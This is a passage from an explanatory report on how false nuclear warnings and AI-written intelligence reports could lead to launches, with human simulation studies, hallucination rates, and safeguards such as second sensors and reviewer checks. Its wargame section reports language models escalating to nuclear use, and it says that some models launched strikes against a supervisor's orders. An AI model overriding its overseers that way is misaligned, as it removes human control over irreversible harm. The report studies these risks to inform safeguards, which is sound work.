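Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg studied the last step, a president's decision to launch. They used a virtual-reality simulation called The Nuclear Biscuit, after the card that carries the president's launch codes. They collected data from Princeton students and Washington policy professionals between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which helped design the simulation.

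Borger (2021), in *'15 minutes to save the world'*, describes taking part as a reporter. A siren sounds in the Oval Office and an officer leads the president to an underground room. A voice reports that sensors have detected 299 missiles leaving Russia, probably aimed at American missile silos, and that about two million Americans would die. When a general appears on a screen, 12 minutes and 44 seconds remain on the clock. The general warns that the United States will lose all its land-based missiles if the president does not decide before the clock reaches zero.

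A military aide then lays out three options on paper. The smallest strike would kill 5 to 15 million Russians, the next 10 to 25 million and the largest 30 to 45 million. Borger asked whether a cyberattack could have caused the warning and learned that nobody could be sure. He rejected all three options and ordered retaliation only if the first missiles landed and proved the attack was real.

Most participants launched. Kütt told Borger in December 2021 that the great majority had picked one of the three options and "only very few decided not to respond". *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Riles's notes to an interview with Weiner, puts the share who launched at two-thirds, even when participants had heard that the warning was uncertain or might be false. A third of participants is more than "very few", so the two statements may describe different groups or different stages of the project. Both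 are summaries, and neither gives the number of participants. Weiner and Kütt deposited transcripts of the sessions and interviews for other researchers (*Nuclear Biscuit*, 2025). Their release, set for December 2025, should make the share easier to check.

The study measures how willing people are to launch on a warning they cannot verify. The simulation ends without revealing whether the missiles were real, so a launch cannot be counted as accepting a false warning or a refusal as dismissing a true one. Human voices deliver the warning, so the study also cannot show whether an AI-written report would be more or less convincing.

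The three sheets of paper probably affected the result. Weiner later ran a survey experiment in which some people saw "don't launch" listed beside the strike options. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports that more people declined to launch with that option listed. Most of the additional refusals came from people who would otherwise have chosen the strike with the fewest deaths. Without it, they seem to have wanted to refuse but either did not think of it or did not feel free to.

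A machine-written report that ended with a list of ways to attack could therefore push a leader towards force even if every statement in it were true. The thesis experiment also leaves it unclear whether the probability or the recommendation to strike persuaded the participants who launched, because its AI gave both.

The designers also decided how hard the simulated staff should press. An aide asked Borger how he could face the country if he failed to respond. Global Zero, which campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons, helped fund and design the project. Its involvement does not make the scenario unrealistic, and real advisers might press harder. But participants begin at a stage that no false missile warning in the United States is known to have reached. The launch rate is therefore better evidence of how presidents might act under pressure than of the risk from a typical false alarm.

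### Threats carried out by computer

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether a nuclear threat is more convincing if a computer would carry it out. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. In one version, Putin threatened to order a nuclear response himself. In another, Russian AI would launch a nuclear weapon automatically if early warning systems detected a NATO missile or strike aircraft.

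Schwartz and Horowitz first surveyed 800 people, who put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon 12.3 percentage points higher when its threat was automated than when Putin kept control. Twenty per cent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, against 10.9 per cent when Putin kept control. The description of the automated threat had stressed that a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for a second survey, of about 1,060 people, and a third survey, of 117 members of Parliament. They call the evidence from the three surveys "somewhat inconsistent" but still think the danger is serious. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), they argue that some states may be tempted to automate launches to coerce others.

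In these surveys, participants judge whether Russia would follow through on a threat that everyone in the story knows it has made. They never see an alarm or decide whether one is true. The surveys are still relevant to false reports because, if the imagined machine fired on early warning alone, a false alarm could start a nuclear war before anyone in Petrov's position could doubt it.

Members of the public thought accidental nuclear use was more likely with the automated system than with human control. The members of Parliament did not see a significant difference, though a sample of 117 might be too small to detect a modest one. It would still be worrying if the people closest to such decisions were less alert to accidents than voters were.

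### Volunteers and warning crews

The five studies are much more informative about accepting false warnings than about dismissing true ones.

| Study | Accepting a false warning | Dismissing a true warning |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator experiment | Measured | Not measured after the AI had failed |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Main measure mixes it with following correct advice | Main measure does not separate it from keeping a right answer |
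| Kahn and colleagues | Measured | Measured, but probably overstated |
| Weiner and Kütt | Not measured; measured launching on an unverified warning | Not measured |
| Schwartz and Horowitz | Not measured; measured belief in threats | Not measured |

None of the volunteers faced real consequences, and it is hard to say which way this biases the results. The thesis gives reasons for both. A person who might start a nuclear war would presumably check more carefully than someone filling in a survey. But fear, noise and exhaustion make checking harder, and a real system might draw on thousands of indicators that no one could read in time.

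Training probably matters more. The best evidence for this comes from the cadets, although they were students identifying aircraft. A warning officer knows how the sensors work and which faults are common. In the indicator experiment, 68 per cent of participants reported no significant relevant expertise, but they could read every indicator. The officers who planned to board the Chinese ship apparently started with only a finished report.

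The volunteers also decided alone. Suppose each of three officers has a 31 per cent chance of accepting a certain false warning, and all three must accept it before it goes further. The chance that it gets through is about 3 per cent if they judge independently, but could stay close to 31 per cent if they all read the same AI assessment and trust it for the same reason. Colleagues therefore protect strongly against false warnings only if some of them look at the original evidence, as officers did in June 1980.

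Averages from hundreds of people are also of little use for predicting how one president would act. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) concludes from survey experiments that attitudes to nuclear strikes depend heavily on context and personal idiosyncrasies, and advises against assuming that leaders will behave predictably. This matters more for the single person who can order a launch than for a warning crew, whose members change from shift to shift.

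The most important difference between the participants and real crews may be experience with the system. Participants in the thesis saw only four assessments before the test. American missile warning crews in 1979 were used to possible threats that came to nothing, which made them more like the group whose AI had failed. The launch rate of 31 per cent therefore probably exaggerates how readily such a crew would believe a false alarm, and the greater danger may be that it would dismiss a real attack.

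An intelligence analyst who uses a chatbot for routine summaries, by contrast, gets mostly adequate answers and misses many of the errors, so the analyst's trust can grow for months before the chatbot makes a dangerous mistake. This experience is closer to that of the group with the reliable AI. The same person might therefore trust a satellite alarm too little and a chatbot's summary too much.

The aircraft studies suggest that labelling advice as machine-made may have little effect on whether people change their answers. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of trials with AI advice and 6.1 per cent with human advice, a difference that could easily be chance. If the same is true of attack warnings, replacing a human author with a language model would not make a false report much more believable. The number of false reports, and whether anyone checked them before they were sent, would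 matter more.

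## Tests of language models as reporters and as players in simulated crises

If readers trust machine-written advice about as much as human advice, as the aircraft studies suggest, the machine's error rate matters a great deal. Some researchers have a language model summarise documents, then count the summaries that contain unsupported statements. Others have a model play the leader of a country in a simulated crisis and record how far it escalates. Summarising is much closer to writing a first report, but the crisis games have received more press coverage.

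### Errors in summaries

Vectara, a software company, publishes a table of how often language models add unsupported information when they summarise a supplied article. An August 2025 copy of the table on Ecosyste.ms shows that the best models did this in fewer than 1 per cent of summaries on Vectara's older test. Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026) reports rates above 10 per cent for two leading models on a newer, harder test in March 2026. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives results from another method, in which a language model looks for errors after seeing examples that people have marked.

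| Test | Model | Date | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara, older test | Gemini 2.0 Flash | August 2025 | 0.7% |
| Vectara, older test | o3-mini-high | August 2025 | 0.8% |
| FaithJudge | o3-mini-high | 2025 | 12.5% |
| FaithJudge | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 6.3% |
| FaithJudge | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 16.1% |
| Vectara, harder test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 10.4% |
| Vectara, harder test | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March 2026 | 10.6% |

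OpenAI's o3-mini-high has an error rate about sixteen times higher on one test than on the other, so a hallucination rate means little unless we know which test produced it. Models released since March 2026 may do better.

The harder test is probably the better guide to intelligence work, where documents are long and messy. At a rate of 10 per cent, an office that produced 50 summaries a day would send out about five containing something that was not in the original. Most of the additions might be trivial, but reports often pass through several offices. If three models in turn summarised each other's text, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one had added something would be 27 per cent (1 − 0.9³).

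In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) tested language models on medical material, where mistakes matter. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised 200 clinical trials for three kinds of reader, producing 1,800 summaries in total. Unsupported claims were the main failure in all three models. Giving the models access to a database of medical knowledge raised an automatic faithfulness score by only 0.013.

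A model can also replace what a document states with something else. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) attributes this to alignment training, the stage in which developers teach a model to behave as they want. The tests, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 in May 2026, compared a plain request for a one-sentence summary with a request to reason step by step first and an instruction to report only what the document stated. In a warning system, this kind of failure could cause a missed attack, because an attack is improbable and a model that toned down improbable statements might remove the sentence reporting it.

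### Hedges, omissions and confidence

None of these rates separately measures how often a model drops a hedge or smooths over a contradiction. A summary can mislead without containing a false statement. In the earlier crisis example, a summary that mentioned the satellite alarm but left out the clear radar would leave its reader estimating the chance of attack at 50 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. That summary would pass a test that looked only for unsupported statements.

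The blog Mr Branding (2025) lists how often models answered wrongly when they should have declined or expressed uncertainty. In late 2025 the rate was 26 per cent for Claude 4.5 Haiku, 51 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. These rates are shares of the questions each model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. If a model answered 70 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 58 per cent would mean about 17 wrong answers and 13 admissions of doubt. The rates do not fully measure calibration because they leave out the models' stated confidence.

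Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute hallucinations to how developers train and grade models. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses gets the best score. They want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks. If a model lost three points for a wrong answer, for example, guessing would raise its expected score only when it had more than a 75 per cent chance of being right. This scoring would suit a warning office better, although a model that learned to say "unknown" too often would be no use in a real attack.

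### Intelligence reports

The closest evidence on intelligence work comes from computer security, where analysts study hackers and their methods. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of research, describes an evaluation of models on three stages of analysts' work: sorting material, searching more deeply, and drafting a report. Models could produce structured drafts in the first two stages, but none wrote a report that analysts would accept on complex cases, such as working out which group was behind an attack. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) had reached a similar conclusion.

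Deciding who is responsible and why they acted is also the hard part of a political warning. But hackers' technical traces differ from diplomatic cables or troop movements, so the result may not apply to political warnings. The review also found no paper that tested whether people make better, faster or better-calibrated decisions with AI-assisted intelligence.

### Payne's twenty-one crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. The powers were loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself.

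On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then simultaneously chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the number Payne had given each one. The model that chose the higher-numbered action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright.

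Nine games could last up to 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12, 15 or 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won.

| Payne's category | Hidden number | Example | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 125 or more | Announcing that nuclear weapons are "under consideration" | All 21; both sides in 95% |
| Tactical use | 450 or more | Striking a military target | 95% |
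| Strategic threat | 850 or more | Threatening major cities | 76% |
| Strategic war | 1,000 | Attacking the capital and population centres | 3 of 21 |

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but the most accommodating action any of them took was to return its forces to their starting positions.

The deadlines seemed to greatly change GPT-5.2's behavior. It reached the tactical level in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. In the games with a deadline, the models knew that the game would soon end and that whoever was behind would lose. They did not have to think any faster, so the result is not evidence about how a president would act with little time to decide. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines came with different stories, so the stories may explain part of the change.

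### What counted as use

The figure of 95 per cent for tactical use may be too high. Payne counted any action numbered 450 or more, which includes a threat to destroy cities, numbered 850, even though a threat involves no launch. Payne mentions three cases in which a model made this threat when no nuclear weapon had been used in the game. If those were three separate games and no weapon was used later in any of them, the number of games with tactical use would be 17 out of 21 instead of 20.

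Reporting results as a percentage of games also makes them sound worse than reporting them as a percentage of decisions. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that even the most aggressive model reached the tactical level or higher in at most 11 per cent of its actions. A low rate per choice can still produce a high rate per game, since the average game contained about 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 10 per cent chance of reaching that level, 96 per cent of games would include at least one such choice.

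King's College London's own publicity added to the confusion. Its headline, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives 95% as the rate of nuclear signalling, but many readers saw the figure reported elsewhere as the rate of nuclear use.

### The argument over the game

The LessWrong critique focuses on the accidents that Payne built into the game. When a model chose a nuclear action, even a warning, the software had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. There were 46 accidents in 21 games, and they caused two of the three all-out wars. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action. Payne's paper reports this, but it also describes GPT-5.2 as "willing" to reach the highest level, which the model never chose.

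Critics also object that the rules rewarded aggression. Payne answers a related complaint, that the Cold War setting primed the models to behave like Cold War leaders. The paper argues that some historical context is useful because models learn from human writing, that each model kept its style whichever country it played, and that the same setting produced very different behaviour. GPT-5.2 was restrained in most open-ended games, so the rules did not force models to escalate. But it lost all four open-ended games it played against other models. Comparing the models cannot show how much the scoring raised escalation across all of them.

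Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both use wargames in their research, argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that games between models provide data about models but very little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They find the escalation unsurprising because the classic books on nuclear strategy dwell on threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons. A model trained on such texts has seen much less about accepting defeat or ending a war.

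Payne largely agrees with Panda and Reddie about the purpose of these simulations. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne writes that nobody is handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT, but that models are starting to support human strategists and people should know how the models reason. Payne is more hopeful than Panda and Reddie about using simulations to study strategy, provided researchers check them against human behaviour. Studying machine-written reports requires data about models, but Payne's models were trying to win, which limits what the results show about models that write reports.

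### Before and after Payne

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) started this line of research. In each simulation, a single model ran eight invented countries, which chose among 27 actions over 14 simulated days. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended towards arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

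A separate model, GPT-3.5, summarised the consequences of the countries' actions each day, and the summary went into the next day's instructions. If GPT-3.5 described a day wrongly, every country would act on the same mistake. Some of the escalation attributed to the models playing the countries could therefore have started with a bad summary.

Rivera and colleagues warned that their instructions to the models probably affected the results, but expected real users to give models similar goals and background. The format of the wargame may also matter. Stanford HAI, the institute that published the team's policy brief, cites a 2021 study that predates simulations in which language models play countries. In that study, wargames with heavy computer automation led to nuclear use more often.

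*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises later work by Xu and colleagues, who found similar behaviour in 12 models, including newer ones such as Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1. Better reasoning did not prevent it, and some models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, found that simple changes can reduce escalation. They repeated part of the 2024 game with one small model, Mistral-7B. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent, and making its output less random cut the score by up to 48 per cent. The first change also eliminated nuclear actions, but there had been only about six across the ten original runs. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models are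 premature. However, their result also shows that the model's behaviour depends heavily on the wording of its instructions, which is a risk if an officer has to write them in a hurry.

The largest recent test found less nuclear use than Payne's. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put multiple-choice questions to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers, though they chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. Both tests included GPT-5.2. One reason the results differ is that Jensen and colleagues asked separate questions and gave no territory to the more aggressive side.

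The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question five times, with the options in a different order each time, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not see this variation. The most consistent model in crises, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was also the one that most often chose nuclear use.

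The country a model advised affected its answers more than added sentences about a threat to that country's survival and a possible nuclear strike. Averaged across models, the share of nuclear answers was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy, but a difference caused by language is harder to defend. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave models an identical nine-round history and asked for one final decision. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of the result, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

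### Models that receive a warning

One of Payne's scenarios comes close to a test of false warnings. In it, the models received intelligence that the opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike. In one game, Gemini 3 Flash acted on this intelligence and launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 noted that confidence in the intelligence was only moderate and began by pulling its forces back.

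Claude's caution is encouraging because its instructions were contradictory. They described confidence in the report as high, but one country's profile rated its intelligence much lower. Still, neither model could be right or wrong about the warning. The scenario also included the premise that failing to strike first meant certain destruction, so Gemini may simply have been following that premise.

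*Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game between models, included an early warning signal for nuclear launches, but the signal never went off. In all 46 matches that ended with a launch, the losing model had no warning that a weapon was on its way. The matches therefore do not show whether a warning would have led to a counter-launch.

A direct test exists, but it used old models and very few runs. In *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same task as the human volunteers in the indicator experiment. In the final crisis, GPT-3.5 launched in none of ten runs without the AI's alarming assessment and in nine of ten with it. GPT-4 launched in none of ten without it and in four of ten with it. A gap as large as GPT-4's would appear by chance about 9 per cent of the time if the assessment had no effect.

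Tao also found that, given identical indicators, the models' average estimates of the risk were significantly higher than people's in three of the five crises. A model's report can therefore overstate the danger before anyone asks the model what to do. In five of the nine runs in which GPT-3.5 launched after the false warning, its explanation cited the indicators and did not mention the other AI's assessment. An officer who read that explanation would think the original evidence was alarming, when the other AI's assessment had probably tipped the decision.

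### Choosing a move and writing a report

A model playing in a simulated crisis has a goal and must choose an action, while a model writing a report has to state what is known. The same model could be reckless in a game and accurate in a summary. The chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo made a reporting error that no wargame score would have predicted.

The game results are relevant when a report also suggests what to do. Jensen and colleagues defend their multiple-choice format partly by noting that military planners offer leaders a short list of options. But they acknowledge that their list left out asking for more information, and Payne's 30 actions also omit this option. When a warning is doubtful, waiting for radar data is often the best move, but neither test let a model choose it.

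None of these experiments has a model write a warning that somebody else then acts on. Researchers could test this cheaply by giving a model a file on an invented crisis and asking for a one-paragraph report. The file would contain one faulty satellite reading, a radar that has detected nothing and three messages that repeat the satellite reading. Other files would describe a real attack. Repeating the request many times would show how often the model left out the radar result, counted the repeats as separate sources or played down a real attack. Human analysts could write reports from the same files, and officers who did not know whether a person or a model had written each report could then decide whether to wake the president.

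## Safeguards in warning systems and intelligence offices

A summary that leaves out a clear radar reading does harm only if nobody checks it against the radar before acting. Most proposed safeguards try to ensure that someone does this check, or to make it faster. Speed matters because an officer can spend an afternoon on a report about a ship but only a few minutes on one about a missile.

### A second sensor or source

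American missile warning officers already need a second, independent sensor to confirm a warning, so they have to wait minutes for a missile to rise into a radar's view. This check fails if the same problem causes errors in both sensors, or if the object is real but harmless, like the Norwegian rocket of 1995.

The rule also has to cover times when the radar is not working. If officers must then treat the satellite warning as unconfirmed, an enemy could delay the response to a real attack by disabling the radar first. If they may act without the radar, a power cut is enough to remove the safeguard. Agahi suggests that software could look for unusual patterns in sensor readings and tell operators when a sensor is faulty, so officers would at least know whether a radar showing no missiles was working.

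Commanders who act on written intelligence do not seem to have an equivalent rule, although a second source can be just as useful to them. An opinion article in Stars and Stripes (2023), a newspaper for the American armed forces, describes a false alert from October 2023, when American bases in Iraq and Syria were under frequent attack. AI-powered systems reported to military and political leaders that an attack had killed American troops. Information from the ground then showed that nobody had died, and the article says this averted a possible military response. The article may overstate the danger, but people at a base can account for the soldiers there without relying on the reports the software processed.

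The same article describes a harder case, the explosion at Al-Ahli hospital in Gaza that month. AI systems that monitored social media and news sent alerts to policymakers while posts and reports were blaming Israel. Witnesses at the hospital could confirm the explosion but could not tell by looking who had caused it. A second source is much more useful for confirming what happened than for establishing who did it or why.

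### Labels and sources

An AI-written report could carry a label that identifies it as such and a link from each claim to the original evidence. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already labels its fully automated products. A label takes almost no time to read, but the aircraft experiments suggest that it may change few decisions. The links are more useful. In the ship report, the sentence about nuclear components would have had to link to a line in the manifest or a particular intercept, which a reader with the right clearance could have opened in a minute or two.

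The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the United States' intelligence agencies, already has a sourcing rule for analysts. Under its *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, analysts must include sourcing information in every version of a "covered analytic product" that they send out, with some exceptions. They should combine references to individual sources with descriptions of those sources and a summary statement about them. A companion directive, *ICD 203*, adds that the descriptions should cover whatever affects a source's quality and credibility.

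According to *Show Your Work*, a guide by pangearesearch, the rule applies only to "covered" products, which each agency designates in consultation with ODNI. It is not publicly known whether the ship report was covered. A command at war sends out many quick reports, and its staff may resist a rule that makes each one slower to write.

Both directives date from January 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists, years before a chatbot could have written the ship report. Pangea Research, which explains intelligence standards to people outside government, points out that neither directive tells analysts how to document their use of an AI tool. ODNI signed a newer standard in December 2024 that does, but only for material that anyone can find or buy. Federal News Network reports that it covers citing AI-powered commercial services. The chatbot in the ship case combined public information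 with secret intercepts, so this standard would have covered at most part of what it used.

Many of the more general rules on AI tell agencies to make further rules. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* sets policy for governing the AI that intelligence agencies develop, buy or use. DataGuidance's *ODNI discloses Intelligence Community Guidance on Acquisition and Use* describes interim guidance from November 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Under the U.S. Code, intelligence agencies' AI policies must be consistent with ODNI's ethics principles and with any principles the director develops on documentation and auditability. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the same law, the director must also review the policies every year, and the intelligence community's chief AI officer must set testing standards based on risk. Under the Pentagon's own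 principles, military AI should be traceable, reliable and governable, as Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*.

Lillis and Cohen reported that the government has no single standard for verifying what AI tools produce. Testing a model before an agency adopts it can show how often it makes mistakes, but a watch officer with one AI-written paragraph needs more specific guidance, such as which documents to open before passing the paragraph on and how long to spend on them.

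Links to sources can also fail as a safeguard. A language model may cite a real document that does not support its claim, or cite another machine-written summary. Some readers will lack clearance to read a cited intercept, and others will see a reference and assume that somebody has checked it.

Software could do part of the checking. After 1980 NORAD compared each outgoing message with the data behind it, which was easy because missile counts can be checked for an exact match. Prose is harder to check because deciding whether "machine parts" and "possible nuclear components" match takes judgment. A second language model could make that judgment in seconds, but it may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the report.

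### What the reviewer can see

The operation against the Chinese ship stopped because officials rechecked the intelligence behind the report. Agahi treats relying on AI assessments without such a check as a central danger. The obvious proposal is to require the check before anyone sends a report, or at least before anyone acts on it.

A common phrase for this safeguard, "keeping a human in the loop", also describes the ship incident, which had people at every stage, from the analyst to the commanders who planned the boarding. Any of them could have stopped it, but the commanders apparently had only the finished text.

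A reviewer's approval is informative only if true reports are more likely to get it than false ones. Suppose that nine in ten reports are right, and that a reviewer who reads the original evidence stops 80 per cent of the false ones and 5 per cent of the true ones. A true report is then 4.75 times as likely to pass as a false one (0.95 divided by 0.20). If a report passes, the odds that it is right rise from 9 to 1 to about 43 to 1, a chance of about 98 per cent.

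If the reviewer sees only the machine's summary, and false summaries read just like true ones, the reviewer will approve both equally often. Approved reports will then be no more reliable than unreviewed ones, still right only nine times in ten. They may do more harm, because a commander could take the reviewer's signature as evidence of a real check.

A reviewer who has only a summary can still judge whether it is plausible, as Petrov did in 1983 when he doubted that the United States would start a war with five missiles. But this check catches only claims that seem implausible. During a war with Iran fought partly over fears of an Iranian nuclear weapon, a claim about a secret cargo of nuclear components probably seemed believable. Language models are also good at producing text that fits what readers expect.

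Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop similarly worried less about AI output that people can validate without time pressure than about output that supports a rapid decision and that nobody can validate. They also cited research in which people followed a machine's instructions despite obvious reasons not to. Relying on machines might also gradually weaken the skills reviewers need.

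According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, it is unclear what meaningful human control would consist of if AI speeds up events so much that people need AI to keep up. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports similar concerns from a September hearing in Washington. *Erroneous AI-Generated Military Report Nearly Leads to U.S. Action Against Chinese Vessel* (Torres, 2026) recounts a complaint from one of CNN's sources that the military had no real guidance on how human oversight of AI targeting would prevent civilian deaths.

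In a better review, the reviewer would first read the manifest and the intercepts, then write a one-sentence conclusion, and only then open the machine's text. If the text disagreed with the reviewer's conclusion, that would be a reason to stop. This takes longer than reading a summary, so the office would lose some of the speed it bought the software for.

The staff time needed depends on how many reports are checked this way. If a command issued 3,000 reports a month and each check took 20 minutes, reviewers would need 1,000 hours, or six to seven full-time people. If the command checked only the 2 per cent most likely to lead to the use of force, it could spend three hours on each and need only 180 hours. But somebody would have to recognise the dangerous reports in advance. The first reader of a dull note about a cargo manifest may not realise that troops will be sent towards a ship because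 of it.

A missile warning leaves no time for a three-hour check. The equivalent is to compare the warning with direct sensor data, as Strategic Air Command began doing after June 1980. This takes perhaps a minute, provided that fusion software has not replaced the duty officer's separate display of the data.

### Room for doubt in the report

In 1990, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board advised analysts to set out rival explanations and the harm of wrongly rejecting each. Similar American analytic standards now require analysts to explain their uncertainty and consider alternatives. The standards also define probability terms numerically. "Likely" means a chance of 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" means 80 to 95 per cent, and "almost certain" means 95 to 99 per cent.

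In the ship's case, such a report might have consisted of three short sentences: "The manifest contains an item that could have a nuclear use. It could also have an ordinary industrial use. No second source supports either reading." A commander could have read that in ten seconds and would probably have asked for more evidence before launching aircraft.

Careless copying can undo these hedges. If one office changes "likely" to "very likely" and the next changes that to "almost certain", a claim with a 60 per cent chance of being true looks nearly proven. A language model that rewrites the text at each stage could make such changes unnoticed. Sending the original probability with the text, in a field the software cannot edit, would prevent this.

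The number may be wrong. A language model can attach 70 per cent to any sentence, and can produce five rival explanations in a second without evidence for any of them. If every report ended with a similar list, readers would soon skip it. A report would be more useful if it named the one alternative that best fits the evidence and the observation that would rule it out, such as an inspection of the containers.

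Hedging can also do harm when the threat is real, because a leader who reads that an attack is "likely, but a sensor fault is possible" may wait for certainty that cannot arrive in time. The report should therefore include when the next evidence is due. If radar coverage will begin in four minutes, the leader can decide whether there is time to wait for it.

### Drills and corrections

NORAD and Hawaii's agency both moved to separate test data from live data only after a false alarm. This separation costs money but takes no time in a crisis, which makes it more attractive than most safeguards.

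A test on a completely separate copy does not prove that the real equipment works. After 1980, NORAD kept testing its live lines but used a test message that could never look like an attack.

Military exercises generate thousands of realistic documents, including invented intelligence reports about missile movements. If an office stores them in the same archive as real reports, a language model that searches the archive may retrieve an invented report and summarise it as fact. A heading that reads "exercise" may not prevent this, since the model may copy only the paragraph below it. Storing exercise documents in a separate archive that the model can search only during exercises would be safer, but this would still fail if somebody pasted exercise text into an ordinary message.

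A correction prepared in advance can shorten the harm from a false report, though it can't prevent the report. Oliveira and McGinnis both drew this lesson from Hawaii, which now has a template for correcting an alert. Such a template takes about an hour to write, and could have saved much of the 38 minutes Hawaii took to correct its false alert in 2018.

Corrections to a secret intelligence report are harder to deliver, because other offices may have copied its claims into their own reports. Suppose a false report goes to 40 offices and a quarter of them summarise it for ten readers each. A correction sent to the original 40 would miss up to 100 people, who would not know that their information came from the withdrawn report. If every claim carried a link to its source, software could find the reports that repeated it and send their readers the correction.

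The channel for corrections also needs protection. An enemy that could send a convincing false correction during a real attack would gain minutes, so the all-clear needs the same proof of origin as the warning. Officers should test that procedure in advance, or they may spend the minutes after a false alarm looking for a password, as Hawaii's governor did.

### Permission to disbelieve the machine

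In *Command and Control and AI, Oh My!* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), the retired US Army officer Christopher Heatherly proposes a "Petrov's Law" modelled on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The proposal, which has no legal force, would reserve the final decision to preserve or take life for "the uniquely human ability to rationalize, empathize, and understand" the consequences. Heatherly would let AI search databases, compare reports and offer options, but would leave command to people.

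Heatherly supports the law by imagining 1983 with an AI in Petrov's place. The AI classifies the false warning as real and passes it to the General Staff, whose officers are too removed from the system's daily operation to recognise the mistake, and the Soviet Union launches. The comparison assumes that Petrov kept the warning to himself, but in the better accounts he telephoned his superiors and told them it was false.

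Petrov told his superiors that the machine was wrong, and he knew its software well enough to be worth believing, but he did not make the final decision. A president who personally orders a launch on the basis of a false AI-written report would satisfy the proposed Petrov's Law. A rule that protected the people lower down, who can still see the evidence, would be closer to what Petrov did.

Heatherly comes closer to this in a separate concern about commanders who overrule their software. An AI tool may rate one outcome as more likely while a commander, drawing on experience, acts on another. Heatherly worries that if superiors will not defend that choice when it goes wrong, commanders will learn to follow the tool's estimates and their approval will become a formality. Petrov received a reprimand for his logbook even though he was right that the warning was false.

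An organisation could reduce this fear by judging officers on the evidence they had at the time and by recording each doubt along with the machine's output. Counting both would show whether officers were overruling the software too often or too seldom. The statistics would then treat a false alarm that someone stopped as useful information about the system, and people would have less reason to hide it.

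The workshop participants also recommended training in critical thinking about AI under high stress. Such training is hard to design because exercises distort the base rate. If half the alarms in training represent real attacks, officers get used to alarms that have an even chance of being true. If the share is realistic, they may never practise recognising an attack. Instructors could address this by grading officers more on whether they looked for the right evidence in the time available than on whether they guessed correctly.

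An officer may doubt a warning within seconds, but resolving the doubt can take minutes, so encouraging too much doubt would lead to missed attacks. Officers should probably be allowed to report that a warning looks false, as Petrov did by telephone, and to ask for another check. But they probably should not be allowed to withhold the warning from everyone else, because then one tired person could hide a real attack.

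### Fail-safe reviews

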